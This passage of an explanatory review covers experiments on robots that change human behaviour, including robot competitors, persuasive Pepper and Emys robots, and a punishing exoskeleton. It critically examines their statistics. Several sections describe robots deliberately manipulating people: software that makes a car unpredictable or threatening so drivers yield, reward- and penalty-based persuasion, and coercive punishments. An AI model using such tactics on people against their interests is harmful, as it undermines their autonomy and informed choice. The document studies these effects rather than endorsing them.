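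People came close to doing that. When the robot's score counted against them, each extra robot point lowered their own score by 0.043 points on average (standard error 0.014). When it counted in their favour, each extra robot point raised their score by 0.023 points, but the standard error was 0.018, so the true effect could easily be zero. The difference between the two effects, 0.066 points, is statistically clearer (standard error 0.023).

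These effects are tiny. Going from the slowest robot to the fastest, a change of 40 points, lowered the average person's score by about 1.7 points out of 20 under the first formula. With a $2 prize, those points were worth about three cents. Under the second formula, the same change raised the score by about 0.9 points out of 22. An extra dollar of prize money also raised scores by only about a third of a point, so the full range of prizes mattered slightly less than the full range of robot speeds. Students who had agreed to count Gs for 20 minutes apparently worked about equally hard whatever the prize or the robot's speed. Dreyfuss and colleagues suggest that a robot's speed might matter more in jobs where effort responds more to money, which is plausible but untested.

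People's opinions of the robot changed much more than their effort. Over the same 40-point range, liking for the robot fell by about 0.6 on a five-point scale when its score counted against them, and rose by about 1.2 when it counted in their favour. They rated a faster robot as more competent under both formulas, even when they liked it less. A faster robot also lowered their confidence in their own ability, by about 0.9 on a seven-point scale under the first formula and 0.3 under the second.

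A pay scheme can therefore make a robot more likeable, and being liked is one way to gain power over people. The robot in these experiments never made a mistake, so they don't test whether people who profit from a robot's output overlook its errors. Such people would have a motive to do so, because a worker whose bonus depends on total output loses money by reporting a bad weld that nobody else would have caught.

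### The disappointment account

Why would a faster robot discourage anyone, if each point still buys the same chance of winning? Dreyfuss and colleagues explain it by disappointment aversion. People judge a result against what they expected, and falling short hurts more than a pleasant surprise pleases. For a prize v and a cost of effort C, the value of a round is

U = −C + pv + p(1 − p)v − λp(1 − p)v.

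The second term is the expected prize. The third is the average pleasure of winning when one might have lost, and the last is the average pain of losing when one might have won. λ measures how strong the pain is relative to the pleasure, and disappointment aversion means that λ is greater than 1.

With a $2 prize and λ = 2, one more point always adds two cents to expected winnings. At a 30% chance of winning, it also makes the result more uncertain, because it raises the person's hopes while they will still probably lose. The extra expected disappointment takes off about 0.8 cents, so the point is worth only about 1.2 cents. At a 60% chance, another point makes the result less uncertain and is worth about 2.4 cents. A fast robot puts the person at 30% under the first formula and at 60% under the second, so it should discourage effort under the first and encourage it under the second.

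Some of the evidence fits this explanation. When asked how they had decided how hard to work, about twice as many people described the predicted pattern as the opposite one, though many said they had just done their best. Another possible explanation is that people treat the robot's score as a target and give up when it is too high. That would explain why effort drops under the first formula, but not why the drop disappears under the second.

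The account also predicts that the robot's speed should matter more when the prize is larger, but the data show no sign of this, perhaps because the prize had so little effect. The researchers varied the robot's speed at random within each experiment but didn't randomly assign people to a formula, so some of the difference between the two groups could come from something else. For example, the experiments took place about eight months apart, and participants received $10 for attending the first and course credit for attending the second.

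Disappointment aversion requires only expectations about money, not feelings toward the robot. In human teams, feelings also affect how hard people work. In *Rac(g)e Against the Machine?*, Corgnet, Hernán-González and Mateo found that people who worked with robots did less than people who worked with other people for the same pay, especially when the team shared its earnings. They attribute the shortfall under team pay to a lack of altruism toward robots and of social pressure from them, and the shortfall under individual piece rates to a lack of envy. A bonus for total output may therefore improve a person's opinion of a robot while removing one of the usual reasons to work hard for a team, not wanting to let anyone down.

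### Games with a machine partner

The person counting Gs could not help or harm the robot. Researchers use simple games to study cases where each side can help or harm the other. Each player chooses whether to cooperate, and everyone's choices determine how much money each player earns.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players earns more by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if neither does. For example, a person and another company's delivery robot might share a loading bay, where clearing the bay after using it costs $1 worth of time and saves the next user $3.

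| | Robot clears the bay | Robot leaves a mess |
|---|---|---|
| **Person clears the bay** | Each side gains $2 | Person loses $1, robot's side gains $3 |
| **Person leaves a mess** | Person gains $3, robot's side loses $1 | Neither side gains |

The person is always a dollar better off leaving a mess. If both sides reason this way, they both get nothing when they could have had $2 each.

A public goods game extends the problem to a group. Suppose four players have 20 tokens each and can put any number into a shared pot, which the experimenter multiplies by 1.6 and divides equally. If everyone puts in everything, the pot grows from 80 tokens to 128 and each player gets 32. If one player keeps their 20 tokens, the pot grows from 60 to 96, so the other three get 24 each and the free-rider ends up with 44. Each token in the pot returns only 0.4 tokens to the player who put it there, so each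 player earns more by keeping their tokens, but if everyone does this, they all end up with 20.

Experiments with such games have repeatedly found that people cooperate with partners they believe are machines, but less than with partners they believe are human. This difference is called the "machine penalty". Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues review this work in *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners assumed to be machines* (2025), including a 2016 study by Sandoval and colleagues in which people played a prisoner's dilemma with a robot. Designers have tried to remove the penalty by giving robots eyes, emotional expressions or human-like bodies, with little success.

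Makovi and colleagues tried rewards and punishments instead, in an on-screen public goods game with nearly 2,000 people and no physical robots. Groups of four played 20 rounds with the 1.6 multiplier. All the players were human, but the researchers told some of them that their three partners were machines. The deception makes sense because a real machine might play differently from a person, and then nobody could tell whether people were reacting to its moves or to its being a machine.

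In some groups, players could pay to reward or punish each of their partners after every round. The table shows how many more tokens people contributed when they thought their partners were human.

| What players could do between rounds | Machine penalty in tokens (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| See only the group's total | 2.4 to 4.0 |
| See each player's contribution | 1.5 to 5.8 |
| See contributions and give rewards | 2.2 to 5.9 |
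| See contributions and punish | 1.0 to 4.2 |
| See contributions, give rewards and punish | −1.5 to 2.3 |

Rewards alone and punishments alone each raised contributions by about as much for supposed humans as for supposed machines, so people still contributed less to groups of supposed machines. When both tools were available, this gap was no longer detectable, partly because people contributed 1.8 tokens more to groups of supposed machines than they did with either tool alone. They also contributed about one token less to groups of supposed humans, which narrowed the gap further, though this drop could be due to chance.

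Players used only 2 to 4% of their opportunities to punish, compared with 31 to 73% of their opportunities to reward. Most of punishment's effect seems to have come from the threat of it. When only rewards were available, people who had just received two or three from supposed machines tended to contribute less in the next round, perhaps to check whether the rewards would continue. They did not do this when the machines could also punish. Makovi and colleagues noticed this pattern only after seeing the data, so it still needs a separate test. If it holds up, the threat of punishment may keep people contributing even when a machine almost never punishes them.

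Contributing to a shared pot also differs from obeying. Nobody in this game gave advice that could be wrong, and its rules made higher contributions good for the group.

### Who gets the machine's money

The loading-bay table uses the label "robot's side" because a robot has no use for $3. The game changes depending on whether anyone else gets that money. If the robot's owner gets it, the two sides together gain most, $4, when both clear the bay. If nobody gets it, the most any human can gain is the $3 a person gets by leaving a mess for a robot that clears up. Refusing to cooperate then harms no one, and it would be odd to call it a bias against machines.

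More than 160 studies have examined cooperation with machines, and according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Sample Project*, they differ drastically in what they tell participants about who receives the machine's earnings. Some have a "token player", a person who collects whatever the machine earns. Others tell participants that nobody collects the earnings, or don't mention the issue.

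*Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* (von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis) compared these arrangements in an online experiment with 1,198 people. Participants cared substantially more about a machine partner's earnings, and reciprocated its kind or unkind behaviour more, when they knew that a person would receive the money than when they knew nobody would. Participants who were told nothing about the machine's earnings cared little about them. The 2022 preprint compares their beliefs with those of 150 people in a follow-up survey and concludes that people without this information form self-serving beliefs, since it is easier to keep the money if you assume that nobody else would get it.

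Some of the machine penalty in earlier studies may therefore be a sensible response to a machine that earns money for nobody, or may come from people finding it convenient to assume that nobody gains. At work, a robot's output usually benefits somebody, such as the employer, a customer or the colleague at the next station. An employer who wants staff to make room for a robot could start by telling them who benefits. This only helps if staff wish that person well, and with some employers it might backfire.

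### Returning a robot's consideration

Reciprocity, which means treating others as they treat you, also affects whose advice people take. People give more weight to the opinions of another person who has listened to theirs. Zonca, Folsø and Sciutti (2021), in *The role of reciprocity in human-robot social influence*, tested whether people do the same for a robot. Participants first met iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot. They then judged the distance between two dots flashed on a tablet, saw an estimate they believed was iCub's, and could move their answer toward it. A second group did the same with a computer as the partner. The robot was out of sight during the task, and the same algorithm produced the estimates in both groups.

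The partner, either a robot or a computer, was more accurate than every participant, but people didn't notice and under-relied on it. On average they moved 35% of the way toward the robot's estimate and 26% of the way toward the computer's, when moving most of the way would have served them better.

In the next stage, the participant and the partner took turns making the final decision. The partner sometimes moved a long way toward the participant's estimate and sometimes barely moved. People did not follow the robot or the computer more when it had moved toward their estimates, so they did not reciprocate as people do with each other. People whose robot deferred to them lost confidence in its ability, and their own first estimates became less accurate, but they still moved toward its estimates as much as before.

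Zonca and colleagues suggest that people thought less of the robot but were too polite to show it, since they believed it could see their decisions. In a final block, after which they expected no further dealings with the robot, people moved toward its estimates slightly less. That fits the explanation, but the drop was not significantly larger than in the computer group. If politeness was the cause, people sometimes keep following a robot they have stopped believing in, even when they have an incentive to be as accurate as possible. Following it did them no harm in this case, because the robot was better at the task than they were.

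### Robots that plan to change people's behaviour

So far the robot's effect on people has been a by-product of its speed or its opinions. Engineers also write software that predicts how a person will react to each possible action and chooses the action whose reaction suits the robot best. Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, define this formally. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Let π⁰ᵣ be the robot's original policy and π⁰ₕ the person's usual one. A new robot policy π′ᵣ is influential if

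E[robot's total reward | π′ᵣ] > E[robot's total reward | π⁰ᵣ]

and the person, when facing π′ᵣ, follows a policy other than π⁰ₕ. The E stands for the expected value. In words, the robot does better than before and the person behaves differently.

For example, a person is speeding in the left lane of a motorway, and an autonomous car in the right lane gets a higher reward when the person drives at a safe speed. If the car merges in front of the person, the person has to slow down, so the merge is influential. The definition doesn't require that the person be better off or that the robot's reward measure anything worthwhile. The merge also resembles a threat, because refusing to slow down would cause a crash, though the crash would harm the car too.

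In the driving tests, people scored points for getting down the road, and the autonomous car scored points for holding them back, with a penalty for collisions. Sagheb and colleagues first tested a common kind of software, which assumes that people always react to the same move in the same way. Forty-five people chose their moves from a menu online, and ten drove a simulated car with a steering wheel and pedals. Each met the autonomous car 36 times, on a motorway, at a junction and at a roundabout. At first people tended to slow down or give way, but by the end they had worked out what the car was going to do, and they passed it more often or got further along the road.

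To address this, the researchers model how people adapt. Their software watches what a person does and estimates both their current strategy (such as defensive driving) and the rule by which they change it. For example, a driver who has yielded to five merges may start accelerating at the sixth. The software also takes later encounters into account when choosing the car's moves. In a simulated-driving study, 20 people met each version of the car 60 times, and the car using this software held them back more than two simpler versions did.

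It did so partly by being less predictable, in participants' ratings, than the other versions. Participants also said they had to change their own driving more. A test with a real drone used unpredictability deliberately. Eleven people walked back and forth across a room to build a tower of blocks while the drone kept crossing their path. One version of the drone always backed off at the same distance. Another switched at random between backing off early and waiting until the person was very close. The random version spent significantly less time in reverse because people gave way to it more often.

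This conflicts directly with the advice in *Coactive Design*, which lists predictability as one of three things a robot needs to be a good partner. A drone that people can't predict crosses the room sooner, while the people wait. The experiments are also somewhat encouraging about over-reliance on machines, because people stopped yielding to the simpler car within a dozen encounters at each kind of road, without being told to. However, they could see at once what they lost by yielding, which a person who follows a robot's bad advice often can't.

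### Steering people to reveal their goals

A robot can use the same kind of planning to find out what a person wants. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that some moments reveal more about a person's goal than others. A cook who fetches an onion could be making a stew or a salad, but once the cook is holding kale, with a pan and a bowl both within reach, the next action will show which. The paper calls such a moment a critical decision point.

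To find these points, the software holds a list of possible goals and, for each goal i, a set of probabilities πᵢ for the person's next action. It adds up how far these predictions disagree across all pairs of goals:

M(s, H) = Σ D(πᵢ, πⱼ),

where s is the current state, H is the history of actions and D is a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. A state is a critical decision point if M exceeds a chosen threshold. The robot looks several moves ahead and picks an action that is useful for the task and likely to bring the person to such a point. In the kale example, it finishes fetching the ingredients that both dishes need and leaves the pan and the bowl to the cook.

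It then updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Suppose stew and salad seem equally likely, and a cook would put the kale in the pan nine times in ten when making stew but one time in ten when making salad. If the cook puts the kale in the pan, the probability of stew rises from 50% to 90%. Fetching an onion would have left it at 50%, because the cook is equally likely to do that for either dish.

In simulated cooking, 30 recipes took 18.7 steps on average when nothing went wrong. This method wasted 0.7 steps per meal, while three other methods wasted between 7 and 11. Ghose and colleagues then tried it on a real robot arm, with one of the researchers as the cook. Their method added one step for a smoothie and three for a parfait, compared with seven to ten for the other methods.

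This steering mostly benefits the cook, who gets the right dish sooner without having to explain it. But the robot can only consider dishes on its list, and it assumes the cook never changes their mind. If the cook wants something else, the robot will still pick the closest match and start fetching items for it. Some cooks would object, but others might use what they were handed, as the cook with the mushroom did in Karli and colleagues' kitchen.

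The same method works against a person whose goals conflict with the robot's. Ghose and colleagues had a wheeled robot hunt a second one that a person drove by remote control. The hunter let itself be seen so that the other robot would flee toward a point where its possible routes split, then moved out of sight and watched which route the other robot took. It caught its target in about 27 steps, while searching at random took about 39 more steps and simply giving chase took about 24 more. The driver was again a researcher following a prepared strategy. A driver with money at stake might learn to take the wrong route on purpose, much as the people in Sagheb's simulator learned to stop giving way.

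## Robots that offer rewards and penalties to persuade people

The robot arm that competed with people at counting Gs changed their chances of winning a prize, but it never asked them for anything. A robot can also both give advice and control the money, like a supervisor who instructs staff and decides their bonuses. Saunderson and Nejat (2021), in *Persuasive robots should avoid authority*, tested this using Pepper, a humanoid robot about four feet tall. Pepper persuaded people more as a helper than as the one in charge, and more with rewards than with penalties.

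### Pepper in charge and Pepper as helper

The experiment separated formal authority, which comes from a role such as boss or teacher, from real authority. Real authority is control over decisions, often about money, as Saunderson explains in the University of Toronto's *If robots need to persuade humans, they shouldn't resemble authority figures*. In French and Raven's terms, formal authority is legitimate power and real authority is reward or coercive power.

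The researchers randomly assigned 32 people aged 18 to 41 to two versions of Pepper, half to each. For one half, Pepper was the experimenter. It called the participant into the room, asked them to sit down and ran the session alone, while Saunderson watched through a camera. In Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?*, he recalls that people looked around for a human and that most were visibly uncomfortable for up to two minutes. For the other half, Saunderson ran the session himself and said that Pepper was there to help.

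The tasks tested attention and memory, and were hard enough that people might want advice. Hopkin plays recordings of two of them in *To Better Persuade a Human, a Robot Should Use This Trick*. In one, people listened to a list of directions (up, down, left, right) and worked out where on a grid the directions led. One person guessed row 6, column 1, and Pepper suggested row 7, column 1. In the other, Pepper said it had counted seven police stations and asked for a final guess.

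Every task thus had a first answer, a suggestion from Pepper and a final answer. Saunderson and Nejat measured persuasion by how far the final answer moved toward the suggestion. For a numerical answer, this is what studies of on-screen advice call weight of advice:

persuasion = (final answer − first answer)/(Pepper's suggestion − first answer).

Popular Science reports that Pepper's persuasiveness as a helper was around 60% for both men and women. As experimenter, it was around 45% for women and only 25% for men. With equal numbers of men and women, that would average 35%, about 25 percentage points lower than for the helper. The effect is large, but only 16 people had Pepper as experimenter, and probably about half of them were men. The sex difference in particular needs to be replicated, since Saunderson had not seen one in his earlier studies. He calls his own explanation, that the robot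 threatened the men's autonomy, "a bit speculative".

People did not rebel against Pepper, either. All of them finished the study, and most of those who had the robot as experimenter changed answers to follow its hints.

The two conditions differed in more than Pepper's role. Saunderson was in the room only when Pepper was the helper, and in Hopkin's recording the experimenter turns to the robot after the first guess and asks what it thinks. Asking for the robot's opinion implies that it is worth having, so some of the helper's influence may have come from Saunderson. A third condition, in which he sat silently in the room while Pepper ran the session, would help separate his influence from the robot's.

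According to Cosmos' *Beware the robot bearing gifts*, Pepper's suggestion was always the right answer, though participants didn't know this. Every refusal was therefore a mistake, and putting Pepper in charge led to more of these detrimental overrides. The same reluctance might protect people from a robot boss that is wrong, or it might disappear when the robot is wrong in a way people can't detect. An experiment in which Pepper was sometimes wrong could have shown which is true.

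### Rewards first, penalties second

Each participant started with $10, which could grow or shrink with their performance, and did a set of three tasks twice. According to the university, Pepper offered money for correct answers in the first round and threatened to deduct money for incorrect ones in the second. According to Cosmos, the friendly Pepper used rewards and the authoritative Pepper used penalties. If so, the researchers could not have separated the effect of the money from the effect of the role. The university's version fits the researchers' summary better, because they report separate results for money and role.

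Pepper took money for wrong answers, not for disobedience, so a participant who ignored the robot and got the answer right would have lost nothing. The penalty condition was therefore milder than the word suggests, and it wasn't coercion in the sense of penalizing refusal. The sums were also small. Cosmos reported that Pepper deducted $10 for incorrect responses, but one such deduction would have taken the whole stake, so $10 was more likely the most that anyone could lose.

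The order of the two rounds is a bigger problem. If everyone had the reward round first, as the university describes, the difference between rewards and penalties could be partly due to order. By the second round, people had practised the tasks and may have felt less need of help, or they may have been tired of Pepper. But if they had noticed that Pepper kept being right, they should have followed it more as time went on, and the experiment would understate the advantage of rewards. The usual remedy is counterbalancing, in which half the participants start with penalties.

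Popular Science reports percentages by role and sex rather than by reward and penalty, so they don't show how large the advantage of rewards was.

### The prospect-theory explanation

Saunderson and Nejat explain that advantage with prospect theory, an account of risky choices developed by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. According to the theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, such as the $10 they already have, rather than by how much money they end up with. The reference point works like the baseline that philosophers use to tell offers from threats.

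The theory adds two claims about how gains and losses feel. Each extra dollar matters less than the one before, and a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. A common way to write this, for an amount of money x, is

v(x) = x^0.88 for gains, and v(−x) = −2.25 × x^0.88 for losses.

Suppose someone can choose between a certain $0.50 and a 50% chance of $1. Both are worth $0.50 on average. The table shows how the formula values each option, and how it values them when the same amounts are losses.

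| | $0.50 for certain | Even chance of $1 or nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Loss | −1.22 | −1.13 |

The certain 50 cents is better when people can win money, but the gamble is less bad when they can lose it, because it leaves a chance of losing nothing. People should therefore play safe with gains and take risks with losses. The 2.25 doesn't affect either choice, since it multiplies both numbers in the bottom row, so the preference for gambling with losses comes entirely from the exponent.

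This theory explains the result with Pepper only if participants saw the robot's suggestion as the safe option and their own guess as the gamble, which Saunderson and Nejat infer from the result. In that case, people would take Pepper's suggestion when they could win money and keep their own guess when they could lose it. If they saw the robot as the gamble, which would be natural for someone who had never met one, the theory would predict that penalties persuade more than rewards.

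Another difficulty is that loss aversion should make people more willing to take good advice under a threatened penalty, which is the opposite of what happened. Unlike a guaranteed 50 cents, a person's own answer is a gamble. If a correct answer earns a fixed sum, their answer and Pepper's are gambles for the same money and differ only in their chance of being right. Suppose a person thinks Pepper has a 70% chance of being right and their own guess has a 50% chance. With $1 to win, the formula values Pepper's answer at 0.70 and their own at 0.50. With $1 to lose, the values are −0.68 and −1.13. Pepper's answer is better in both cases, and by a wider margin when there is money to lose.

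The explanation could still hold if people expected partial credit. A participant might think Pepper's count would reliably be close enough to earn something, while their own would be either exactly right or too far off to earn anything. Following Pepper would then resemble taking the sure 50 cents. Researchers could test this by asking people, before they give a final answer, how likely they think each answer is to be right and how far off it might be.

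Other explanations do not depend on a theory of risk. People may have disliked a robot that reminded them about deductions and become less willing to listen to it. Hopkin mentions that a bossy robot that does this is creepy, and some participants in the authority condition called Pepper "inhuman" and "creepy". The threat of a deduction may have felt like an attempt to control them, and so provoked reactance. They may also have doubted that a robot could legitimately fine them. Or the penalties may have made them concentrate harder, so that they trusted their first answers more. The fixed order alone could also have produced the result.

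### Jokes, facts and three boxes of coffee

Mojgan Hashemian and colleagues in Lisbon ran three experiments on the same subject, using French and Raven's bases of power. The first, reported in *Social Power in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hashemian, Paiva and colleagues, 2019), had two robots compete for a person's choice. The 51 participants sat one at a time at a table with three boxes of coffee capsules that looked the same and two identical Emys robots, which have expressive faces, blinking eyes and moving heads. Each robot promoted one box, and nobody promoted the middle one. The Expert robot gave facts about the quality of its coffee, while the Joker told jokes, which the researchers counted as a social reward. They swapped the robots' voices between participants so that a more pleasant voice would not favour one strategy.

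People rated the two robots differently for warmth and competence, but the robots were similarly persuasive. The researchers conclude that both strategies are viable, and point out that a robot can run out of money but not jokes.

The middle box was meant to show whether the robots had any influence at all. Someone choosing at random would take it one time in three, so two unpersuasive robots would together still get about 34 of the 51 choices. The robots' boxes also had names on them and the middle one had nothing, which might make it look like the odd one out. Hashemian (2019) acknowledges in *Persuasive Social Robots using Social Power Dynamics* that the experiment couldn't settle which robot was more persuasive or why, and that it needed a control group.

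The Joker's reward was also unusual because the robot told its jokes while making its case, so participants heard them whichever coffee they then chose. The Joker may have gained its influence by being likeable, which in French and Raven's scheme would be referent power. A robot that promised a joke only to participants who chose its coffee would be a better test of reward, though it would probably be less persuasive.

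### Reward, coercion and a control group

The second experiment dealt with some of these problems. *Persuasive Social Robots using Reward/Coercion Strategies* (2020) describes 90 people who made a real choice between two options while a robot tried to get them to take the less desirable one. Hashemian, Couto and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Reward/Punishment Strategies in the Persuasiveness of Social Robots*, compared a condition in which the robot used a reward, one in which it used a punishment, and a control.

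The robot got people to choose the less desirable option. This is stronger evidence of influence than the coffee-box experiment provided, because people had a reason to choose the other option. Participants gave the robot similar ratings for warmth and for discomfort whether it rewarded or punished them. This suggests either that the punishment was mild or that people didn't hold it against the robot. With 90 people in three conditions, the study could also have missed a modest difference.

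The result's relevance to coercion depends on what people stood to lose. The summaries of the experiment call the penalty "coercion" in one place and "punishing users" in another but don't give its form or size, so the word "coercion" isn't evidence of severe pressure. A penalty can influence a choice only if people expect it beforehand, so there was presumably some warning. Hashemian had worried about this part of the work in 2019, asking why a robot should have the right to punish people and whether it would be ethical. A researcher with those doubts seems unlikely to have designed a harsh penalty.

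In the third experiment, a robot repeatedly tried to persuade the same people, offering no reward, a low reward or a high reward. Hashemian, Couto and colleagues (2023), in *Building Persuasive Robots with Social Power Strategies*, report that the robot's influence did not weaken with repetition and might even grow in some circumstances. A stronger use of power did not necessarily persuade people more.

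The robot's influence did not fade with repetition, unlike that of the autonomous car in Sagheb's experiments, which lost its influence over drivers who lost ground every time they gave way. People who get a reward each time they go along with a robot have no such reason to stop. If this explanation is right, the influence lasts because of the rewards and would end when they stop. A few rounds without rewards at the end of the experiment could test this.

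A high reward might persuade no more people than a low one if most people hardly care which option they get. A small reward would then be enough to persuade them, and the few who do care may want far more than an experiment can pay. The size of the reward would matter more for people with real but moderate preferences. Larger prizes also had little effect on effort in the G-counting experiments, so low stakes seem to weaken the effect of money in more than one kind of laboratory task.

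### Where the two groups agree and conflict

Both groups found that a robot can change what people choose by offering rewards. They seem to disagree about penalties. Saunderson and Nejat found them less persuasive than rewards, while Hashemian and colleagues list coercion among the bases of power that increased a robot's influence.

The two results are compatible because the experiments used different comparisons. The Lisbon group compared each strategy with a control group. The Toronto experiment, as the university describes it, had a round with rewards and a round with penalties, but none without money. Pepper was less persuasive when it threatened deductions than when it offered rewards, but it might have been either more or less persuasive than if it had just given its suggestion.

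The penalties were also for different things. Pepper's depended on whether an answer was correct, while the Lisbon robot used its punishment to move people toward a particular option, which is closer to coercion. People who are penalized for errors have a reason to look for the best adviser, and may decide to rely on their own judgment. If they are penalized for refusing, they have a reason to go along whatever they think of the advice. Penalties for refusing would probably produce more compliance, even if people resent them.

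A robot that people like less can also influence them more. Hou and colleagues judge the evidence on robots' coercive power inconclusive, but they cite a robot exercise coach that used harsh language. People found it less friendly than a polite version but exercised harder for it. Experiments on punishing mistakes have had less encouraging results. Hou and colleagues think it unclear from the Lisbon studies as a whole whether any base of power works better than the others.

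The groups' findings on expertise also differ. In the coffee experiment, facts and jokes worked about equally well. In an earlier study of Saunderson's, emotional appeals such as "I'll be happy if you do this" worked better than logical ones such as "I can count perfectly, so this is the answer". Only the logical appeals had any bearing on whether the robot was right. A robot that says it will be happy if people agree, or sad if they don't, is offering a small social reward or penalty. Saunderson notes that people helped the robot even though they knew it didn't have the feelings it described.

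Hashemian avoided using authority in 2019 because a robot with authority over people in a laboratory did not seem believable. Saunderson and Nejat built such a robot, and their participants' discomfort suggests that Hashemian's concern was reasonable. Neither group tested a robot whose authority came from a real employer.

### A worse choice is not a wrong answer

Hashemian's participants gave up a better option, but their choice between coffees was a matter of preference rather than fact, so it isn't evidence that rewards make people follow a robot's mistakes. Suppose a person values good coffee at $6 and plain coffee at $4, and a robot offers $3 to anyone who takes the plain one. The plain coffee and the money are worth $7 together, so the person gains $1 by accepting. If the robot instead threatens to take $3 from anyone who chooses the good coffee, that option is worth only $3, and it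 still makes sense to choose the plain one, even though the person ends up $2 worse off than if the robot had not intervened.

Suppose a robot counts eight police stations when there are seven, and offers $3 to anyone who agrees with it. The money may make agreeing worthwhile, but the count is still wrong. If someone else later relies on it, that person is harmed by the error while the one who agreed keeps the $3. The same thing often happens at work. A worker may collect a bonus for following a robot's schedule and never meet the customer who gets a faulty part as a result.

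The person who answers "eight" may not believe it, because rewards can change what people report without changing their judgment. People who have come to believe in the eighth station need a way to check the count, while those who are only saying so need a pay scheme that doesn't reward that answer. Asking people again in private, once they can no longer earn money for their answer, would show which has happened.

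Newer robots can give reasons as well as apply pressure. In *Exploring persuasive interactions with generative social robots* (2025), a Pepper robot running on a large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, tried to change how people divided money among charities. It almost always gave reasons, which were usually short unless the person asked for more. It named specific amounts in 32 of its 36 suggestions, mostly small changes from what the person had chosen. For example, it told one participant that health crises were urgent and that a global health charity should therefore get 50 francs. People can examine a reason in a way they can't examine a joke or a deduction. But there is no correct way to divide money among charities, so nobody could show that Pepper's suggested division was wrong.

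In *Persuasion, pride and prejudice*, a robot argues for an incorrect solution to a mathematics problem, so a student who accepts the solution has made an actual error. The design also tries to minimize cues such as authority and likeability, so that the robot has to rely on its argument. Adding a reward for agreement would test directly whether incentives make people accept a robot's mistakes.

If they do, the Toronto results suggest that the friendly robot is the greater concern. People were wary of Pepper when it was in charge and threatened deductions. They were more open to it as a helper with money to give, though that role doesn't make its advice more accurate. James Young, a University of Manitoba computer scientist quoted in Cosmos, warns that banks and restaurants can already use persuasive robots where money is involved, with no oversight.

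## Robots that punish mistakes and enforce rules

Pepper punished wrong answers by taking money from the people who gave them. A robot can also punish a mistake by ordering the person to stop work or by holding them still. For *What Happens When Robots Punish?*, Jois and Wagner (2021) built a robot that did both and compared its punishments with the same ones given by a person. People obeyed the robot less often than the human punisher, although the evidence for this is weaker than it looks.

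### Sorting chips in an exoskeleton

Each of the 40 participants wore an exoskeleton, a plywood frame strapped to the arms, with motors that could lock its joints. They sorted coloured gaming chips from a bin into five containers, each labelled with the name of one colour printed in another, such as the word "red" in blue. A screen showed whether to sort by the word or by the ink, and the rule changed without warning about every 45 seconds. Participants received $11 for taking part and another $3 if they sorted 40 chips in two minutes.

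After a practice round, everyone did two rounds with punishments. Participants received a punishment if they put a chip in the wrong container or averaged more than three seconds per chip over the last three chips. In the verbal round, a recording ordered them to stop and gave the reason, then told them ten seconds later that they could start again. In the combined round, the exoskeleton also locked their arms for those ten seconds. Half the participants did the verbal round first.

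The robot punished 20 randomly chosen people on its own, and the recording had a synthetic voice. For the other 20, the experimenter pressed a button to deliver each punishment, and the recording was in the experimenter's voice. In both groups, software decided when a punishment was due, so the experimenter could not invent one. Everyone knew in advance who would punish them.

Obeying the robot left people less time to sort. Sorting 40 chips in 120 seconds allows three seconds per chip, but someone who stopped three times had only 90 seconds, or 2.25 seconds per chip. Carrying on through a verbal punishment brought no extra penalty, so a person who wanted the $3 did best by ignoring it. Jois and Wagner had deliberately left the briefing vague about whether people had to stop, but they hadn't expected anyone to refuse.

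People complied with every punishment in 21 of 40 rounds under the robot and 30 of 40 under the experimenter. They also made 2.28 more mistakes per verbal round and 1.67 more per combined round under the robot. Jois and Wagner had predicted fewer mistakes with the robot, reasoning that a machine punishes without judging anyone.

But people sorted about as many chips under the robot as under the experimenter. At the target pace, two extra ten-second stops should have meant nearly seven fewer chips, so the most likely explanation is that many people didn't stop. Some said afterwards that they had been hurrying to get the bonus, and a few had taken the verbal punishment as only a warning.

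### How solid the difference is

The difference in compliance has a p-value of 0.036, which means that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 4% of the time. But this calculation treats the 80 rounds as if they came from 80 people, when 40 people each contributed two. Most people behaved the same way in both rounds: 21 complied fully in both, 10 complied fully in neither, and 9 changed. A person's second round therefore adds less information than a round from a new person would. A rough correction for this raises the p-value to about 0.09, which is only suggestive evidence of a difference.

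The scoring also made it harder for a round to count as compliant under the robot. The person had to obey every punishment in the round, and people under the robot received about two more punishments per round. Someone who obeys nine punishments in ten, whoever gives them, would be scored as compliant in 81% of rounds with two punishments, but in only 66% of rounds with four.

The evidence for the gap in mistakes is much stronger (p < 0.001), but the cause is unclear. Jois and Wagner suggest that being punished by a robot may be jarring or make it harder to concentrate. Disobedience could also be the cause, because someone who keeps sorting with locked arms is likely to make mistakes and be punished again. Among the 21 people who complied throughout, the gap was not statistically significant (p = 0.127). This fits the idea that disobedience caused the mistakes, but 21 people are too few to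 rule out the other explanation.

The sensors misread about one chip in 40, so anyone who sorted 40 chips in a round could expect roughly one undeserved punishment. Both groups had the same sensors, so these errors don't easily explain the difference between the groups. Jois and Wagner didn't analyse the undeserved punishments separately. Doing so could have shown whether people stop even when they know they sorted correctly.

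The experimenter also sat in view of everyone, including the people the robot punished, and some of them may have stopped because the experimenter was there. Without the experimenter in the room, the robot might have got even less compliance.

People sorted fewer chips in the combined round than in the verbal one. Jois and Wagner call this effect significant, but its p-value of 0.019 is just above the threshold of about 0.017 that they had set to allow for several comparisons. This matters little, since locked arms should slow people down. More surprisingly, the locks did not guarantee compliance. People failed to comply fully in 12 of 40 combined rounds and 17 of 40 verbal ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

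Participants' opinions differed less than their behaviour. They may have liked the robot a little less when it punished them on its own (p = 0.069), but there was no clear difference in how friendly they found it or how calm they felt. Participants also faced no penalty for disobeying a verbal punishment, so the experiment provides little evidence about a robot that can dock someone's pay for refusing to stop.

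### Stopping strangers in public

The chip sorters had agreed to be punished, but people who encounter a rule-enforcing robot in public have not, and they can walk away. Mizumaru (2023), in *Study on Design of Robot-Induced Social Interactions*, describes an early trial in which a robot drove up to someone who was smoking while walking and asked them to stop. The smoker glanced at the robot and kept walking and smoking.

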